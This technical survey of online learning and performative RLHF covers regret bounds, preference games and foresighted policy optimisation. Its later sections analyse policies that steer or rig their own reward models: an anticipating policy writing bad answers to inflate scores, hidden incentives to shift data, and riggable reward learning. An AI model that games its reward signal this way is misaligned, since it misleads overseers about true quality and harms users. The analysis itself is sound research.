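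Arora, Dekel and Tewari (2012), in *Online Bandit Learning against an Adaptive Adversary*, point out that external regret is an odd benchmark when rewards respond to the learner. It compares the learner's reward with what it would have earned by secretly making different choices while the environment kept reacting to its actual ones. A learner can therefore achieve low regret by making the alternatives worse. If a policy drove its judge to score every answer zero, it would have no further external regret, because no other answer would have scored better.

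### What the standard bounds guarantee

For convex losses, external regret of order √T is achievable by gradient descent, and the proof makes no assumption about where the losses come from. Let φ_t be the parameters in round t, g_t the gradient of that round's loss at φ_t, and u any fixed alternative. A step of size η gives

‖φ_{t+1} − u‖² ≤ ‖φ_t − u‖² − 2η g_t · (φ_t − u) + η²‖g_t‖².

By convexity, the regret in round t is at most g_t · (φ_t − u). When we rearrange and sum over the rounds, most of the distances cancel. If the gradients have length at most g and the parameter set is at most w across, the total regret is at most w²/(2η) + ηg²T/2. At the best step size, this bound equals gw√T. With g = w = 1 and 10,000 rounds, the bound is 100 in total, or 0.01 per round. For strongly convex losses, the bound grows only as log T.

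Dynamic regret is harder to control, and no algorithm can keep it sublinear if an opponent may choose the rewards freely. Besbes, Gur and Zeevi (2014), in *Optimal Exploration-Exploitation in a Multi-Armed-Bandit Problem with Non-stationary Rewards*, limit the opponent with a variation budget V. Each round, they take the largest change in any option's expected reward, and the sum of these changes may not exceed V. Their learner faces a bandit problem, in which it sees only the reward of the option it chose. With k options, the best achievable dynamic regret is of order

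(kV)^{1/3} · T^{2/3},

up to a factor that depends on log k.

Their algorithm runs Exp3, a standard bandit method with external regret of order √T, and restarts it every Δ rounds. Ignoring k, the external regret over all T/Δ batches totals about T/√Δ. Within a batch, the best fixed option can fall behind the best option of each round by about Δ times the variation in that batch, which adds about VΔ overall, where V is the total variation. Longer batches reduce the first term because the learner discards less useful data, but they increase the second because it relies more on data that no longer apply. The two terms balance when Δ is about (T/V)^{2/3}, which gives total regret of order V^{1/3}T^{2/3}.

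In simulations with two options and V = 3, regret grew as T^0.70, close to the predicted T^0.67. When V grew in proportion to √T, the measured exponent was 0.92 instead of the predicted 0.83. If V grows in proportion to T, regret does too, and the guarantee no longer implies that average regret per round shrinks. Less noise doesn't remove the problem. *Variance-Aware Non-Stationary Bandits* (Zhang, 2026) notes that a learner still has to monitor options that may improve while it isn't choosing them.

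### When a learner can control policy regret

No algorithm can guarantee sublinear policy regret against every adaptive environment. Arora and colleagues prove this by taking any learner and choosing an action y that it plays in the first round with some positive probability p. The environment gives a loss of 1 in every later round if the first action was y, and 0 otherwise. The learner's expected loss is about pT, while playing any other action in every round would have lost nothing. Its external regret is zero, because its choices after the first round don't affect the loss.

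The environment in that proof never forgets the first action. If rewards depend only on the current action and the previous M, a simple change to the algorithm works. The learner holds each action for a batch of τ rounds, then passes the average loss to an ordinary bandit algorithm as if the batch were one round. After the first M rounds of a batch, the environment remembers only the current action, so external and policy regret measure the same thing. If the original algorithm has external regret R(J) over J rounds, the policy regret is at most

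τ · R(T/τ) + TM/τ + τ.

Running a bandit algorithm with regret of order √J in batches of about T^{1/3} rounds gives policy regret of order T^{2/3}. In the example of short and long answers, where M is 1, holding each style for about 47 rounds guarantees policy regret of at most 0.043 per round over a million rounds, compared with 0.4 for the coin-tossing policy. Delayed retraining, which Rank and colleagues proposed for gradually changing environments, also keeps a policy in place until the environment has adjusted to it.

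Developers could do the same with a reward model that discards old data, but not with one that pools preference labels from all rounds, because that model's memory grows with every round.

### The learner determines its own variation budget

When rewards respond to the policy, the learner's own movement creates variation. If the sensitivity is ε and r_π is the reward that policy π produces, then

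V = Σ max over y of |r_{π_{t+1}}(y) − r_{π_t}(y)| ≤ ε · Σ ‖π_{t+1} − π_t‖.

V may therefore be large if the learner moves far. It is zero if the learner stays put, though the learner may then be stuck with a poor policy. The theorem of Besbes and colleagues does not directly apply, because it takes the worst case over reward sequences fixed before the run begins, and its algorithm uses V to choose the time between restarts. With an adaptive reward, V depends on the algorithm's choices, including its restarts, so it is unknown until the run is over.

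Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2019), in *Online Learning with Continuous Variations*, replace the budget with an assumption about the response. The loss function in each round depends only on the learner's current decision, and its gradient changes continuously with that decision. They prove that achieving sublinear dynamic regret is equivalent to finding a fixed point of retraining, or stable model. The regret in one round is how much refitting the deployed model to the data it just induced would reduce its loss. If the average reduction tends to zero, some of the deployed models must be nearly stable. Conversely, a learner that has found a stable model can keep deploying it with no further regret. Achieving sublinear dynamic regret is therefore as hard in general as finding a stable model, which is PPAD-complete.

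Low dynamic regret becomes easy to achieve when εL/m is below 1, the condition of the contraction theorem. In the answer-length loop with a = 1, b = 0.5 and an initial length of 0, the answer length differs from the judge's preferred length by 1, 0.5, 0.25 and so on. Under the loss ½(z − φ)², the total dynamic regret stays below 2/3 however long the loop runs. With b = −1, the difference is 1 in every round, so the regret after T rounds is T/2.

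Cheng and colleagues also consider losses that change for outside reasons. If those changes alter the gradient by a_t in round t, the optimum moves by at most εL/m times the learner's last move, plus a_t/m. Summed over rounds, this means that a learner that refits fully each time amplifies outside drift by at most a factor of 1/(1 − εL/m), which is ten when εL/m = 0.9. Only the outside drift then needs a limit fixed in advance, because the contraction limits the movement caused by the learner's own moves.

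### From low regret to a stable mixture

Farina and Perdomo showed in February 2026 that low external regret produces a stable mixture with no assumption about how the data respond. Here the learner is a predictor, such as a reward model. In round t it deploys φ_t, and a data point z_t arrives from D(φ_t). The theorem has two main conditions:

- The loss is bounded, and the learner picks φ_t deterministically from the data so far.
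- Whatever data arrive, the learner's total loss exceeds that of every fixed model on the same data by at most Regret(T), which grows more slowly than T.

Let μ be the uniform mixture over φ₁, …, φ_T. Then for every fixed model φ′,

E[ℓ(z; φ)] ≤ E[ℓ(z; φ′)] + Regret(T)/T,

where on both sides φ is a random draw from μ and z a random draw from D(φ). The expectation also covers the randomness of the training data. No single model can therefore beat the mixture by more than Regret(T)/T on the data that the mixture induces. The distribution map D can be anything, including one that jumps.

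To prove it, fix φ′ and define two quantities for each round:

A_t = the average of ℓ(z; φ_t) − ℓ(z; φ′) over D(φ_t)

a_t = ℓ(z_t; φ_t) − ℓ(z_t; φ′)

The average of the A_t is the amount by which φ′ beats the mixture. Their sum splits into two parts:

Σ A_t = Σ (A_t − a_t) + Σ a_t.

The regret guarantee bounds the second part by Regret(T). For the first part, the past data determine φ_t before z_t is freshly drawn from D(φ_t), so the expected value of a_t given the past is exactly A_t. Each difference A_t − a_t therefore has mean zero given the past, which makes the differences a martingale difference sequence, and their sum has expectation zero. Dividing by T gives the theorem.

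The proof never compares D(φ_t) with D(φ_{t+1}), so it doesn't depend on sensitivity. The regret guarantee has to hold even when the data depend on the learner's choices, but the gradient descent argument above already covers that case. External regret compares the learner with a fixed model evaluated on data that other models induced, and stability is defined by the same comparison.

The theorem holds in expectation, but Farina and Perdomo also prove a version that holds with high probability over the data in a single run. This version requires the loss to change gradually with the parameters, and it adds an error of order √(d log T/T), where d is the number of parameters.

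### A stable mixture for the response that jumps

In the earlier example of a jump, the data point was 1 if the deployed φ was below ½ and 0 otherwise, and retraining alternated between 1 and 0 forever. A mixture that deploys ½ − δ half the time and ½ + δ the other half produces equal numbers of ones and zeros, so the best single model on its data is ½, with a squared loss of 0.25. The mixture's own loss is (½ + δ)², because each of its models errs by ½ + δ. This exceeds the best single model's loss by δ + δ², which is 0.0101 at δ = 0.01 and approaches zero as the two models approach ½.

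Retraining produces almost the same mixture if each round uses all the data so far instead of only the latest. Starting from φ = 0, the models are 0, 1, ½, ⅓, ½, ⅖, ½, 3/7 and so on. From the third model on, every other model equals ½ and produces zeros, and the rest approach ½ from below and produce ones. After 1,000 rounds, the uniform mixture is stable to within about 0.003. The general bound for strongly convex losses is 0.008.

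Fitting each model to all past data is an old online-learning algorithm called follow-the-leader. Its regret over T rounds grows only as log T when the loss is strongly convex. This justifies pooling labels from every round without assuming weak feedback, although the guarantee applies to the mixture of the resulting models.

### What the theorem leaves out

A stable mixture can still perform poorly. Farina and Perdomo cite worst-case examples in which the stable solutions have the highest loss that any model incurs on the data it induces. The policy that only writes long answers is also stable and has low external regret, because short answers score badly once the judge has adapted to long ones.

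The theorem gives no guarantee for the last model alone. In the jump example, no stable model exists, so training for longer can't produce one. Averaging the parameters doesn't help either, because the average is close to ½ and a single model at ½ produces only zeros. Developers would have to keep many reward models and draw one at random for each deployment, and the data would have to respond to the model drawn. The basic method deploys a new model every round, though a follow-up by the same two researchers needs fewer deployments.

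These guarantees are useful only if the learner can achieve low regret. It can with a Bradley–Terry reward model whose score is linear in fixed features, because the loss is then convex in the parameters. With g = w = 1, gradient descent gives a mixture that is stable to within 1.5/√T. Low regret is impossible, however, for a deterministic learner that must pick one of two checkpoints each round if the chosen checkpoint always incurs a loss of 1 and the other a loss of 0. The learner loses T in total, while one of the checkpoints would have lost at most T/2, so the regret is at least T/2. Training all the weights of a neural network is also non-convex, and the standard regret bounds don't cover it.

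The same requirement is a limitation in reinforcement learning, where a stable mixture of policies may not exist when transitions respond to the learner. Mandal attributes this to the difficulty of achieving low regret while transitions change.

The theorem extends to a case the contraction theorem excluded, in which developers continue from last round's policy and the data depend on the whole history of reward models. Farina and Perdomo show that the proof still works if each round's distribution is an arbitrary function of that history. The guarantee then covers only the sequence of models as it was actually deployed, because redeploying a random model from the sequence later could produce different data.

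### Preference games

A judge can stay frozen while the reward still moves, if it compares answers instead of scoring them one at a time. Let p(y ≻ y′) be the probability that the judge prefers y to y′ for a given prompt. If developers compare each answer with answers from the current policy, the reward is

r_π(y) = the average of p(y ≻ y′) over y′ drawn from π.

The function p stays fixed, but r_π changes whenever π does. Training against this reward is a game in which two policies each try to win more than half of the comparisons. At a Nash equilibrium, no other policy beats the equilibrium policy more than half the time. When one answer beats all the others, always giving that answer is an equilibrium.

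Preferences can also form a cycle. *Stackelberg Learning from Human Feedback* (Pásztor, Kleine Buening and Krause, 2025) illustrates this with three groups of annotators, each with a consistent ranking. Suppose 40% rank three answers A, B, C, 35% rank them B, C, A, and 25% rank them C, A, B. The table below gives the probability that the row answer beats the column answer.

| | A | B | C |
|---|---|---|---|
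| A | 0.50 | 0.65 | 0.40 |
| B | 0.35 | 0.50 | 0.75 |
| C | 0.60 | 0.25 | 0.50 |

Answer A beats B, B beats C, and C beats A. A Bradley–Terry model gives each answer one score and can't represent this cycle, so the answer it ranks first depends on which pairs were in its training data. If developers fully optimise against the current policy each round, a policy that writes A switches to C, then to B, and then back to A. The only equilibrium policy writes A 50% of the time, B 20% and C 30%. Every answer wins half of its comparisons against this policy.

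External regret is the right measure in such a game. Any policy that plays against itself wins half the time, so every fixed policy would earn ½ per round and policy regret is always zero. If the learner has low external regret, its average policy approaches equilibrium. To see why, let π̄ give each answer its average probability over the run. The average reward for always writing y is p(y ≻ π̄), the probability that y beats an answer from π̄, while the learner earned ½ per round. Therefore

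max over y of p(y ≻ π̄) − ½ = Regret(T)/T.

*From Average-Iterate to Last-Iterate Convergence in Games* (Cai, Luo and colleagues, 2025) proves the corresponding result for two separate players and for networks of players whose payoffs sum to zero.

The latest policy can meanwhile move away from equilibrium. Hedge multiplies each answer's probability by exp(η·r_π(y)) and rescales the results to sum to one. The equilibrium above, π*, wins exactly half of its comparisons against any policy, so each step changes the divergence KL(π* ‖ π) by the logarithm of the policy's average of exp(η(r_π(y) − ½)). The policy's average of r_π(y) − ½ is zero, so by Jensen's inequality that logarithm is never negative. The policy therefore never gets closer to equilibrium by this measure, and it moves further away unless all the answers it writes have the same r_π(y).

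### Making the latest policy settle

Developers usually ship the latest policy, so much of the research on these games is about last-iterate convergence, meaning that the latest policy itself approaches equilibrium. A KL penalty can achieve this. The equilibrium of the penalised game solves π ∝ π_ref · exp(r_π/λ), the first section's equation for a policy-dependent reward. That equation can have several solutions in general, but it has exactly one in a preference game with λ above zero.

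Convergence still depends on the step size. Suppose the reference policy in the example is π*, so that π* is also the equilibrium of the penalised game. If each round optimises fully against the current policy, small deviations are multiplied by about 0.087/λ per round, so the policy spirals away from the equilibrium when λ is below 0.087. With small enough steps, the policy converges for any positive λ, because the preferences only rotate it around the equilibrium while the penalty pulls it inwards.

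This convergence is to the equilibrium of the penalised game, which generally differs from the original game's. A smaller penalty brings the two equilibria closer but slows convergence. Cai and colleagues add that the best fixed penalty depends on the number of rounds, so the guarantee applies only to the final round of a run whose length is known in advance. Gradually reducing the penalty removes this restriction, but the error then falls only as T^{−1/4}.

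Optimistic methods count the most recent reward twice, using the extra copy as a forecast of the next reward. The optimistic version of Hedge converges, but it can be arbitrarily slow in the worst case. Cai and colleagues avoid this slowness by deploying the running average of the policies that the optimistic algorithm proposes. Because rewards are linear in the opponent's policy, the reward against the opponent's newest proposal in round t equals t times the reward against this round's average, minus t − 1 times the reward against last round's average. The optimistic algorithm can therefore run as if developers were deploying its proposals instead of the averages. With d possible answers, the policy deployed in round T is within order (log d)/T of equilibrium.

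For the 100-token answers considered earlier, log d is about 1,150, so reaching an error of 0.01 would take about 115,000 rounds if the constant factor were 1. This assumes the learner sees the reward of every possible answer. If it sees only the reward of the answer it wrote, the bound becomes about (d/T)^{1/5}, which is useless when d is 10⁵⁰⁰. A language model is closer to the second case, but neither bound accounts for its network's ability to generalise from one answer to another.

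Methods for language models mostly combine self-play with a KL penalty. Pásztor and colleagues trace this approach to Nash Learning from Human Feedback, which Munos and colleagues introduced with an algorithm based on mirror descent. Mirror descent is a family of methods that includes Hedge. One successor, Iterative Nash Policy Optimization, builds on no-regret learning, and *Robust Nash Alignment under Preference Uncertainty* (2026) describes the method's guarantee as last-iterate convergence in the penalised game. Extragradient Preference Optimization also has a strong last-iterate guarantee. These results apply to idealised updates, and *Efficient Exploration for Iterative Nash Preference Optimization* (2026) still calls the field's online-learning foundations limited. It argues that a policy must deliberately explore, because the judge can only compare answers that some policy generates.

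### Letting one policy answer first

Pásztor and colleagues change the game so that the policies move in turn. A leader writes an answer, and a follower sees it and tries to write one that the judge prefers. The leader maximises its chance of winning against the follower's reply, and each policy has its own KL penalty. With positive penalties and reference policies that give every answer some probability, this game has exactly one solution. Without penalties, it always has a solution in which neither policy randomises.

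In the example, A wins 40% of the time against its strongest rival, B 35% and C 25%. The leader therefore always writes A, the first choice of the largest group, and the follower replies with C. If the follower then revises its own answers, it writes B and then A, so a user who dislikes one answer can get the others by asking for revisions. The Nash policy also produces all three answers, but only by choosing among them at random.

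The algorithm updates the follower faster than the leader. The previous section showed that a slow policy generally doesn't act as a leader, because its gradient omits its effect on the other learner. Here the omitted term is zero once the follower has adapted, because the follower minimises the same quantity that the leader maximises, apart from a penalty on the leader alone. The follower's task is also easier to learn than in simultaneous play, because its best reply to a given answer doesn't depend on how often the leader writes that answer.

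In experiments with models of 0.5 to 8 billion parameters, the follower consistently beat policies from ordinary RLHF and Nash methods, and it improved answers from models it had not trained with. The leader performed only about as well as the Nash policy, so much of the gain may come from giving the follower a draft to improve, which requires generating two answers instead of one.

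## What happens when the policy anticipates the reward model's updates?

A policy that anticipates the reward model's updates can end up better or worse than a myopic one, depending mainly on the labels the reward model learns from. If the labels record a fixed true value, anticipation can remove the incentive to exploit the reward model's errors, but if they drift towards whatever the policy writes, anticipation creates an incentive to make them drift further. The myopic policy's updates omit only the steering term, the part of the full gradient that comes from the policy's influence on the reward model's future parameters.

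### Deriving the steering term

Let φ*(θ) be the reward model that minimises the loss L(θ, φ) on the responses of policy θ. At a minimum the loss has zero slope in φ, and this is true for every θ:

∇_φ L(θ, φ*(θ)) = 0.

Since the left-hand side is always zero, its derivative with respect to θ is zero too. Writing H for the matrix of second derivatives of L in φ, this gives

H · dφ*/dθ + ∇²_φθ L = 0, and so dφ*/dθ = −H⁻¹ · ∇²_φθ L.

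This technique is called implicit differentiation because it finds the slope of φ* without a formula for φ*. It requires H to be invertible, which strong convexity guarantees. A reward model with a convex loss and some regularisation can meet that condition.

Substituting the slope into the chain rule gives the full gradient of the policy's objective J:

dJ/dθ = ∂J/∂θ − (∇_φ J)ᵀ · H⁻¹ · ∇²_φθ L.

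The first term is the ordinary policy gradient, and the rest is the steering term. Its parts, from right to left, measure how a change in the policy pushes on the reward model's parameters, how far those parameters move as a result, and how much that movement changes the policy's reward.

Gauthier and colleagues rewrite the steering term so that it looks like a reward. They use influence functions, a tool from robust statistics that measures how a fitted model changes when one training example gets slightly more weight. For a response y with loss ℓ(y; φ), the influence is

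I(y) = −H⁻¹ · ∇_φ ℓ(y; φ*).

A policy gives a response more weight in the reward model's training data by writing it more often. The steering term is therefore an ordinary policy gradient in which another quantity replaces the reward, and adding the two gives an effective reward:

r̃(y) = r_φ*(y) + ḡ · I(y),

where ḡ is the average gradient of the score with respect to φ over everything the policy writes. A response's effective reward is thus its score plus the rate at which giving it more weight in training would raise the policy's average score.

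Anticipation works best when the reward model is fitted by least squares to a fixed true utility U. If the reward model has an unpenalised constant term, its errors average to zero on its training data. The policy's average score after refitting then equals its average true utility, whatever the policy is. A policy that takes refitting into account therefore maximises true utility minus the KL penalty, even if the reward model is too simple to represent U. If the model is also linear in its parameters, the steering term at each response is U(y) − r(y), so the effective reward is U(y).

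Computing the correction in this result requires the true utility of every response the policy considers. Preference labels provide less information because they only constrain differences between scores, so a policy might gain by raising the scores of all responses together.

### Alignment collapse

If each score is true utility plus an error, a myopic policy optimises the sum of the two, so it moves towards responses that the reward model overrates. Refitting may correct those scores, but by then the policy has moved and can exploit errors elsewhere. Gauthier and colleagues use the term "alignment collapse" for the resulting failure to reach the leader's solution, and they argue that retraining reinforces the errors being exploited.

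Their linear example shows how an error can survive training on true labels, even though such training normally lowers the score of an overrated response. A response is a vector y, the reward model scores it as w · y, and a penalty of (λ/2)‖y‖² replaces the KL penalty. The policy's best response to w is y = w/λ, which points in the same direction as w. Training on that response can only lengthen or shorten w, so if the initial direction is wrong, it stays wrong.

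They prove that with small enough steps and a suitable start the length converges, and that the policy overshoots the best point on its line. With the constants from their accompanying simulation, utility is 10 at a target 3.46 units from the origin and falls off as exp(−0.3 · distance²), with λ = 0.2. If the initial weights point 22 degrees away from the target, the policy settles at a true utility of about 3.9, although another point on the same line would give 6.0. The reward model predicts the 3.9 correctly, apart from a slight effect of weight decay. The example supports the claim that the policy never produces the data that would expose the error, which is weaker than the claim that the error is reinforced.

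Foresighted policy optimisation (FPO) adds a weighted version of the steering term to the policy's objective. Computing H⁻¹ is impractical for a large network, so Gauthier and colleagues make three simplifications. They replace H with the identity matrix, ḡ with the gradient of the response's own score, and the fully refitted reward model with the current one. For squared error, the resulting relaxed correction is

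−(r(y) − U(y)) · ‖∇_φ r(y)‖².

The correction lowers the reward of overrated responses and raises that of underrated ones. Because U is unknown in practice, a lookahead correction is also proposed. In its simplest form, this is the change in a response's score between the last two versions of the reward model, since a falling score probably means the response was overrated.

### The simulations

In the main simulation, the policy chooses a point in ten dimensions. True utility has a single peak of 10 at a target, and the reward model is a neural network with two hidden layers of 32 units. In each of 4,000 rounds, the policy takes 15 gradient steps, and the reward model then trains on the 50 most recent samples, five of them new. The standard policy first approached the target and then drifted away. The policy trained with the relaxed correction, which used the true utility, came close to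 the optimum. These results held across five random seeds.

The ablations suggest that ordinary remedies also work. Widening the hidden layers to 256 units largely eliminated the collapse without any correction. This fits the formula, because a reward model that scores every response correctly has no errors for the steering term to act on. Raising the number of stored samples from 1 to 500 didn't reliably help, but keeping every sample since the start let the standard policy approach the optimum.

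Gauthier and colleagues' derivation requires a strongly convex loss, but the loss was not strongly convex at any of the 81 checkpoints they examined. H⁻¹ therefore did not describe how a unique best fit would respond. They still compared the correction computed with H⁻¹ to the version that replaces H with the identity, and the two pointed in nearly the same direction, with an average cosine similarity of 0.956.

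This agreement is only a weak test of the second simplification. The policy's random variation in this simulation shrinks from 0.1 to 0.001, so all its samples in a round are nearly the same, and the average gradient ḡ is close to the gradient at each one. A language model writes very different responses to different prompts, so ḡ can differ from the gradient at an individual response.

### The language-model experiment

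The policy in the language-model experiment is Llama-3.2-1B-Instruct, trained for 500 rounds with one prompt per round. In each round, it generates eight candidate responses of at most 32 tokens and is trained on one of them. The standard method picks the candidate with the highest reward, while FPO adds a correction to each reward before picking. The reward model is a DeBERTa network in which only the final layer is trained. The preferred response is the one whose tokens have the higher average probability under a frozen copy of the original Llama model.

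Another language model, Qwen3.5-9B, then compared the trained policies' answers to all 817 prompts in TruthfulQA, a set of questions that invite common misconceptions. Its input did not identify which policy had produced each answer.

| Comparison | Wins | Losses | Ties | Win rate without ties | With ties as half a win |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Relaxed FPO against standard | 440 | 256 | 121 | 63.2% | 61.3% |
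| Lookahead FPO against standard | 242 | 201 | 374 | 54.6% | 52.5% |
| Relaxed FPO against lookahead FPO | 446 | 232 | 139 | 65.8% | 63.1% |

The relaxed correction clearly outperforms the standard method here, but it also used more information. It queried the frozen model about all eight candidates, while the standard method obtained a preference only for the one it picked. Some of the gain may come from selecting responses partly by the labeller's judgment, which would help with or without a theory of steering. The correction may also help by keeping the policy close to its starting point, because the labeller prefers text to which the original model assigns high probability. A comparison with the original model would have tested this, but none is reported.

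The lookahead correction uses no extra labels, so it is the fairer test, but its result is weak. The p-value is 0.029 one-sided, or 0.057 if the test also allows for the correction doing harm. Each method was trained only once, so these p-values reflect variation between prompts but not between runs. The estimate behind the correction did work as intended, with the right sign for about 93% of candidates, and the correction changed which candidate won in 224 of the 500 rounds.

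Greater caution may explain part of the relaxed policy's advantage. In one of the paper's examples, the standard policy answers that people use about 2% of their brains, while the relaxed policy declines to answer. The relaxed policy also declines to say which common vaccines permanently modify DNA, while the standard policy correctly answers that none do. The judge is instructed to penalise confident falsehoods, so declining is often safe. All three policies scored about 49% on MMLU, a general knowledge test.

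### Learners that gain by changing their reward

Older work treats the incentive that FPO restores as a danger. *Hidden Incentives for Auto-Induced Distributional Shift* (Krueger, Maharaj and Leike, 2020) studies learners that can improve their performance by changing their own future data. It calls an incentive hidden if the learner behaves as though it were absent, and revealed if the learner would act on it given enough capacity and training. By this definition, myopic training hides the incentive to steer.

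One test is a prediction problem with two targets that both average zero, so the intended predictions are zero. But if the learner predicts more than 0.5 for one target, the variance of the other, σ², drops to zero in the next round. Keeping that prediction just above 0.5 adds about 0.25 to the squared error each round, so it lowers the total error whenever σ² is larger than that. A learner trained with plain gradient descent did not learn to do this, but it often did when population-based training was added. Population-based training runs several learners in parallel and periodically replaces the worst 20% with copies of the best, so it can select for consequences that no individual gradient step takes into account.

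Krueger and colleagues found a similar effect in a simulated recommender system, where population-based training produced earlier, faster and larger shifts in users' interests. They tried moving the learners between copies of the environment so that none would benefit from its own influence. This worked in the simple tests but not in the recommender. Omitting the steering term from the gradient therefore does not guarantee myopic behaviour. If developers run several training loops, each with its own adaptive reward model, and keep the policy with the highest final score, they could select for steering.

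Armstrong, Leike and colleagues (2020), in *Pitfalls of learning a reward function online*, consider an agent that knows how its actions will affect the reward function it learns. They call the learning process riggable if the agent's policy can change the expected result, and uninfluenceable if the reward function depends only on facts about the environment. In their main example, a child learns which career to pursue by asking one parent. The mother will say banker, which brings a reward of 10, and the father will say doctor, which brings 1, so the child asks the mother. It does so even if asking her reduces the reward by 1 under either reward function, because it still gets 9 instead of 1. Yet both reward functions rate asking her as the worse action.

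"Pitfalls of Learning a Reward Function Online" proves that any riggable learning process can lead an agent to choose a policy that is certain to earn less than an alternative under every reward function it might learn, once those functions are suitably relabelled. An agent may also refuse to learn. In a grid-world example where both parents would say doctor, the agent avoids asking them, stays undecided between the careers and collects the banker's money. It earns 4.9 points by its own estimate, but −0.1 under the reward function that either parent would have given. The paper's remedy is to use the reward function that the agent would have learned under a fixed default policy, because the agent's actual behaviour can't affect that function.

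Preference learning from a policy's own responses is usually riggable in this sense because, even if each response has a fixed true label, the policy's responses determine which labels the reward model receives. The labels may also change, as Bob's ratings of conspiracy content did in Carroll and colleagues' example. Carroll and colleagues conclude that existing alignment techniques may systematically reward questionable influence in such settings. Their framework raises a further problem for FPO, which assumes a single true utility to correct towards.

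### One payoff, two kinds of labels

A small calculation shows how both lines of work can be right. Let θ be how strongly a policy's answers show some trait, such as confidence, and let φ be the value that the judge puts on each unit of it. The policy's payoff is

J = φθ − θ²/2.

Suppose the true value of φ is 1, so the best θ is also 1. The judge's labels come from people who get used to what they read, and refitting gives φ = 1 + bθ.

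A myopic policy stops where φ − θ = 0, which gives θ = 1/(1 − b). An anticipating policy's gradient also includes a steering term, bθ, because each unit of θ moves the judge by b and each unit of φ raises the policy's payoff by θ. The full gradient is 1 + 2bθ − θ, which is zero at θ = 1/(1 − 2b). With b = 0.3, the myopic policy ends at 1.43 and the anticipating one at 2.5. Anticipation raises the payoff as scored by the judge from 1.02 to 1.25, but the true payoff falls from 0.41 to −0.63, which is worse than not showing the trait at all. When b is 0.5 or more, the anticipating policy has no optimum and keeps gaining as θ increases without limit, although the myopic loop still converges for any b between −1 and 1.

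This example keeps the payoff formula but uses true labels. Suppose the real benefit of the trait is 1.6θ − 0.3θ², but the reward model can only fit a straight line, φθ. Matching the true label at the current θ requires φ = 1.6 − 0.3θ. After subtracting the same cost of θ²/2, the true payoff is 1.6θ − 0.8θ², which again peaks at θ = 1. The myopic policy ends at θ = 1.23, where 1.6 − 0.3θ − θ = 0. Adding the steering term, −0.3θ, to the left side brings the policy to θ = 1.

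| What the reward model fits | Response of φ | Myopic θ (true payoff) | Anticipating θ (true payoff) | Best θ (true payoff) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Labels that follow the policy | 1 + 0.3θ | 1.43 (0.41) | 2.5 (−0.63) | 1 (0.5) |
| True labels, with too simple a model | 1.6 − 0.3θ | 1.23 (0.76) | 1 (0.8) | 1 (0.8) |

The steering term is positive in the first row and negative in the second, but a negative sign doesn't by itself make anticipation safe. If people tired of the trait, so that b = −0.3 in the first loop, the myopic policy would end at 0.77 and the anticipating one at 0.63, even further from 1. Anticipation helps in the second row because the refitted score equals the true benefit of what the policy does, so maximising the score maximises the benefit. In the first row, the policy itself has caused part of the score, and an anticipating policy maximises that part as if it were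 a real gain.

Most preference data probably fall somewhere between these cases. A program that checks arithmetic gives the same result whatever the policy usually writes, but people's standards for tone or length could easily shift.

### When the approximation changes the incentive

The exact steering term can do harm even when every label is true. Suppose answer A has a true value of 1, answer B has a true value of −5, and a crude reward model must score them φ and −φ. If the policy writes A with probability p, least squares gives φ = 5 − 4p. A myopic policy always writes A, since φ is positive for every p.

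An anticipating policy maximises its average score after refitting, (2p − 1)(5 − 4p), at p = 7/8. It writes the terrible answer one time in eight because those examples make the reward model separate the two answers more widely, which raises the score of A from 1 to 1.5. The average score rises from 1 to 1.125, while the average true value falls from 1 to 0.25.

The relaxed correction gives the opposite incentive. At p = 7/8, the reward model scores A at 1.5 and B at −1.5, so it overrates A by 0.5 and B by 3.5. With a weight of 1, the correction subtracts these errors and restores the true values of 1 and −5, and the policy goes back to writing only A. The exact term lowers A's effective reward to 1.125 and raises B's to the same value. It gives B a bonus because B raises the scores of the policy's other answers. This effect disappears when the response's own gradient replaces the average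 gradient.

Gauthier and colleagues describe the steering term in two opposing ways. They call an optimal policy self-correcting because it discounts overrated responses, but they also write that responses receive a bonus for pushing the reward model to overrate them. The relaxed correction for squared error can only discount overrated responses. Their FPO training experiments use the relaxed and lookahead corrections, so the results are evidence for penalising estimated errors, but not direct evidence for giving the policy its full incentive to steer. In the pairwise version even the direction is uncertain, because shrinking an inflated gap between two responses can raise the scores of both.

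The approximations also behave differently when labels change with the policy. The influence formula assumes that a response's label stays the same when the policy changes. In the first row of the table, a judge that fits its current labels exactly has no error on any response, so the formula gives zero influence, and FPO based on it would settle at 1.43, as the myopic policy does. The lookahead correction is also zero there once the scores stop changing, but until then it rewards responses whose scores are rising. If the policy optimises fully in each round and gives this correction a weight above 1/b, or 3.3 when b = 0.3, the loop overshoots by more each time and never settles.

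### How far ahead the policy looks

Some policies fall between a myopic policy and a leader because they anticipate only part of the reward model's adjustment. *Oracles & Followers* (Gerstgrasser and Parkes, 2023) distinguishes leadership from opponent shaping, a family of methods that includes LOLA and M-FOS. Unlike a leader, an opponent-shaping learner lets the other agents learn only a little between its own updates, and it tries to predict and exploit how they learn.

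If the judge moves a fraction η of the way to its new value in each round, a policy that anticipates one such move ends at θ = 1/(1 − b(1 + η)). With b = 0.3, θ is 1.49 for η = 0.1, 1.82 for η = 0.5, and 2.5, the same as the leader's, for η = 1. So when labels follow the policy, anticipating a small move adds only a little distortion. In this respect, FPO is closer to opponent shaping than to leadership, because replacing H with the identity amounts to anticipating a single gradient step.

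Leading can also be hard to learn. Gerstgrasser and Parkes prove that reinforcement learning by a leader can diverge if the followers switch to their best response immediately, because the leader's reward then depends on its whole policy while the algorithm assigns credit to individual actions. This becomes a standard reinforcement learning problem if the followers adjust within the leader's episode, where the leader can experience the adjustment. For a language model, episodes would have to be long enough to include updates to the reward model. Ordinary reinforcement learning on such episodes could teach the model to steer those updates without anyone adding a steering term.

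A policy can act as a leader even when the reward model learns with low regret. Suppose the policy stays at a fixed θ, and the reward model's loss is strongly convex with constant m. A model at distance d from the best fit has a loss at least (m/2)d² higher than the best fit's, so after T rounds the average squared distance is at most 2·Regret(T)/(mT). With m = 1 and a total regret of 5 over 10,000 rounds, this bound is 0.001. A policy that commits to θ = 2.5 in the first loop will therefore receive nearly the full payoff of a leader.

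This argument assumes that the policy already knows which θ to commit to. *ReLExS* (Huang, Li and Xie, 2024) claims that a leader can find its equilibrium by reinforcement learning whenever the follower has no regret. The proof treats every sequence of follower actions as nearly as good as the best one. That doesn't follow from low regret on the sequence the follower actually plays, so the claim remains unproven.

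## Do language-model judges satisfy the sensitivity assumptions?

Nobody has shown that language-model judges satisfy the sensitivity assumptions. The contraction theorem guarantees that retraining converges if the data respond weakly enough to the model, but no published study appears to have measured that response in a loop that retrains a judge. Part of the response can be calculated, and when the KL penalty is small, the worst case is far stronger than the theorem allows, though real loops may behave much better.

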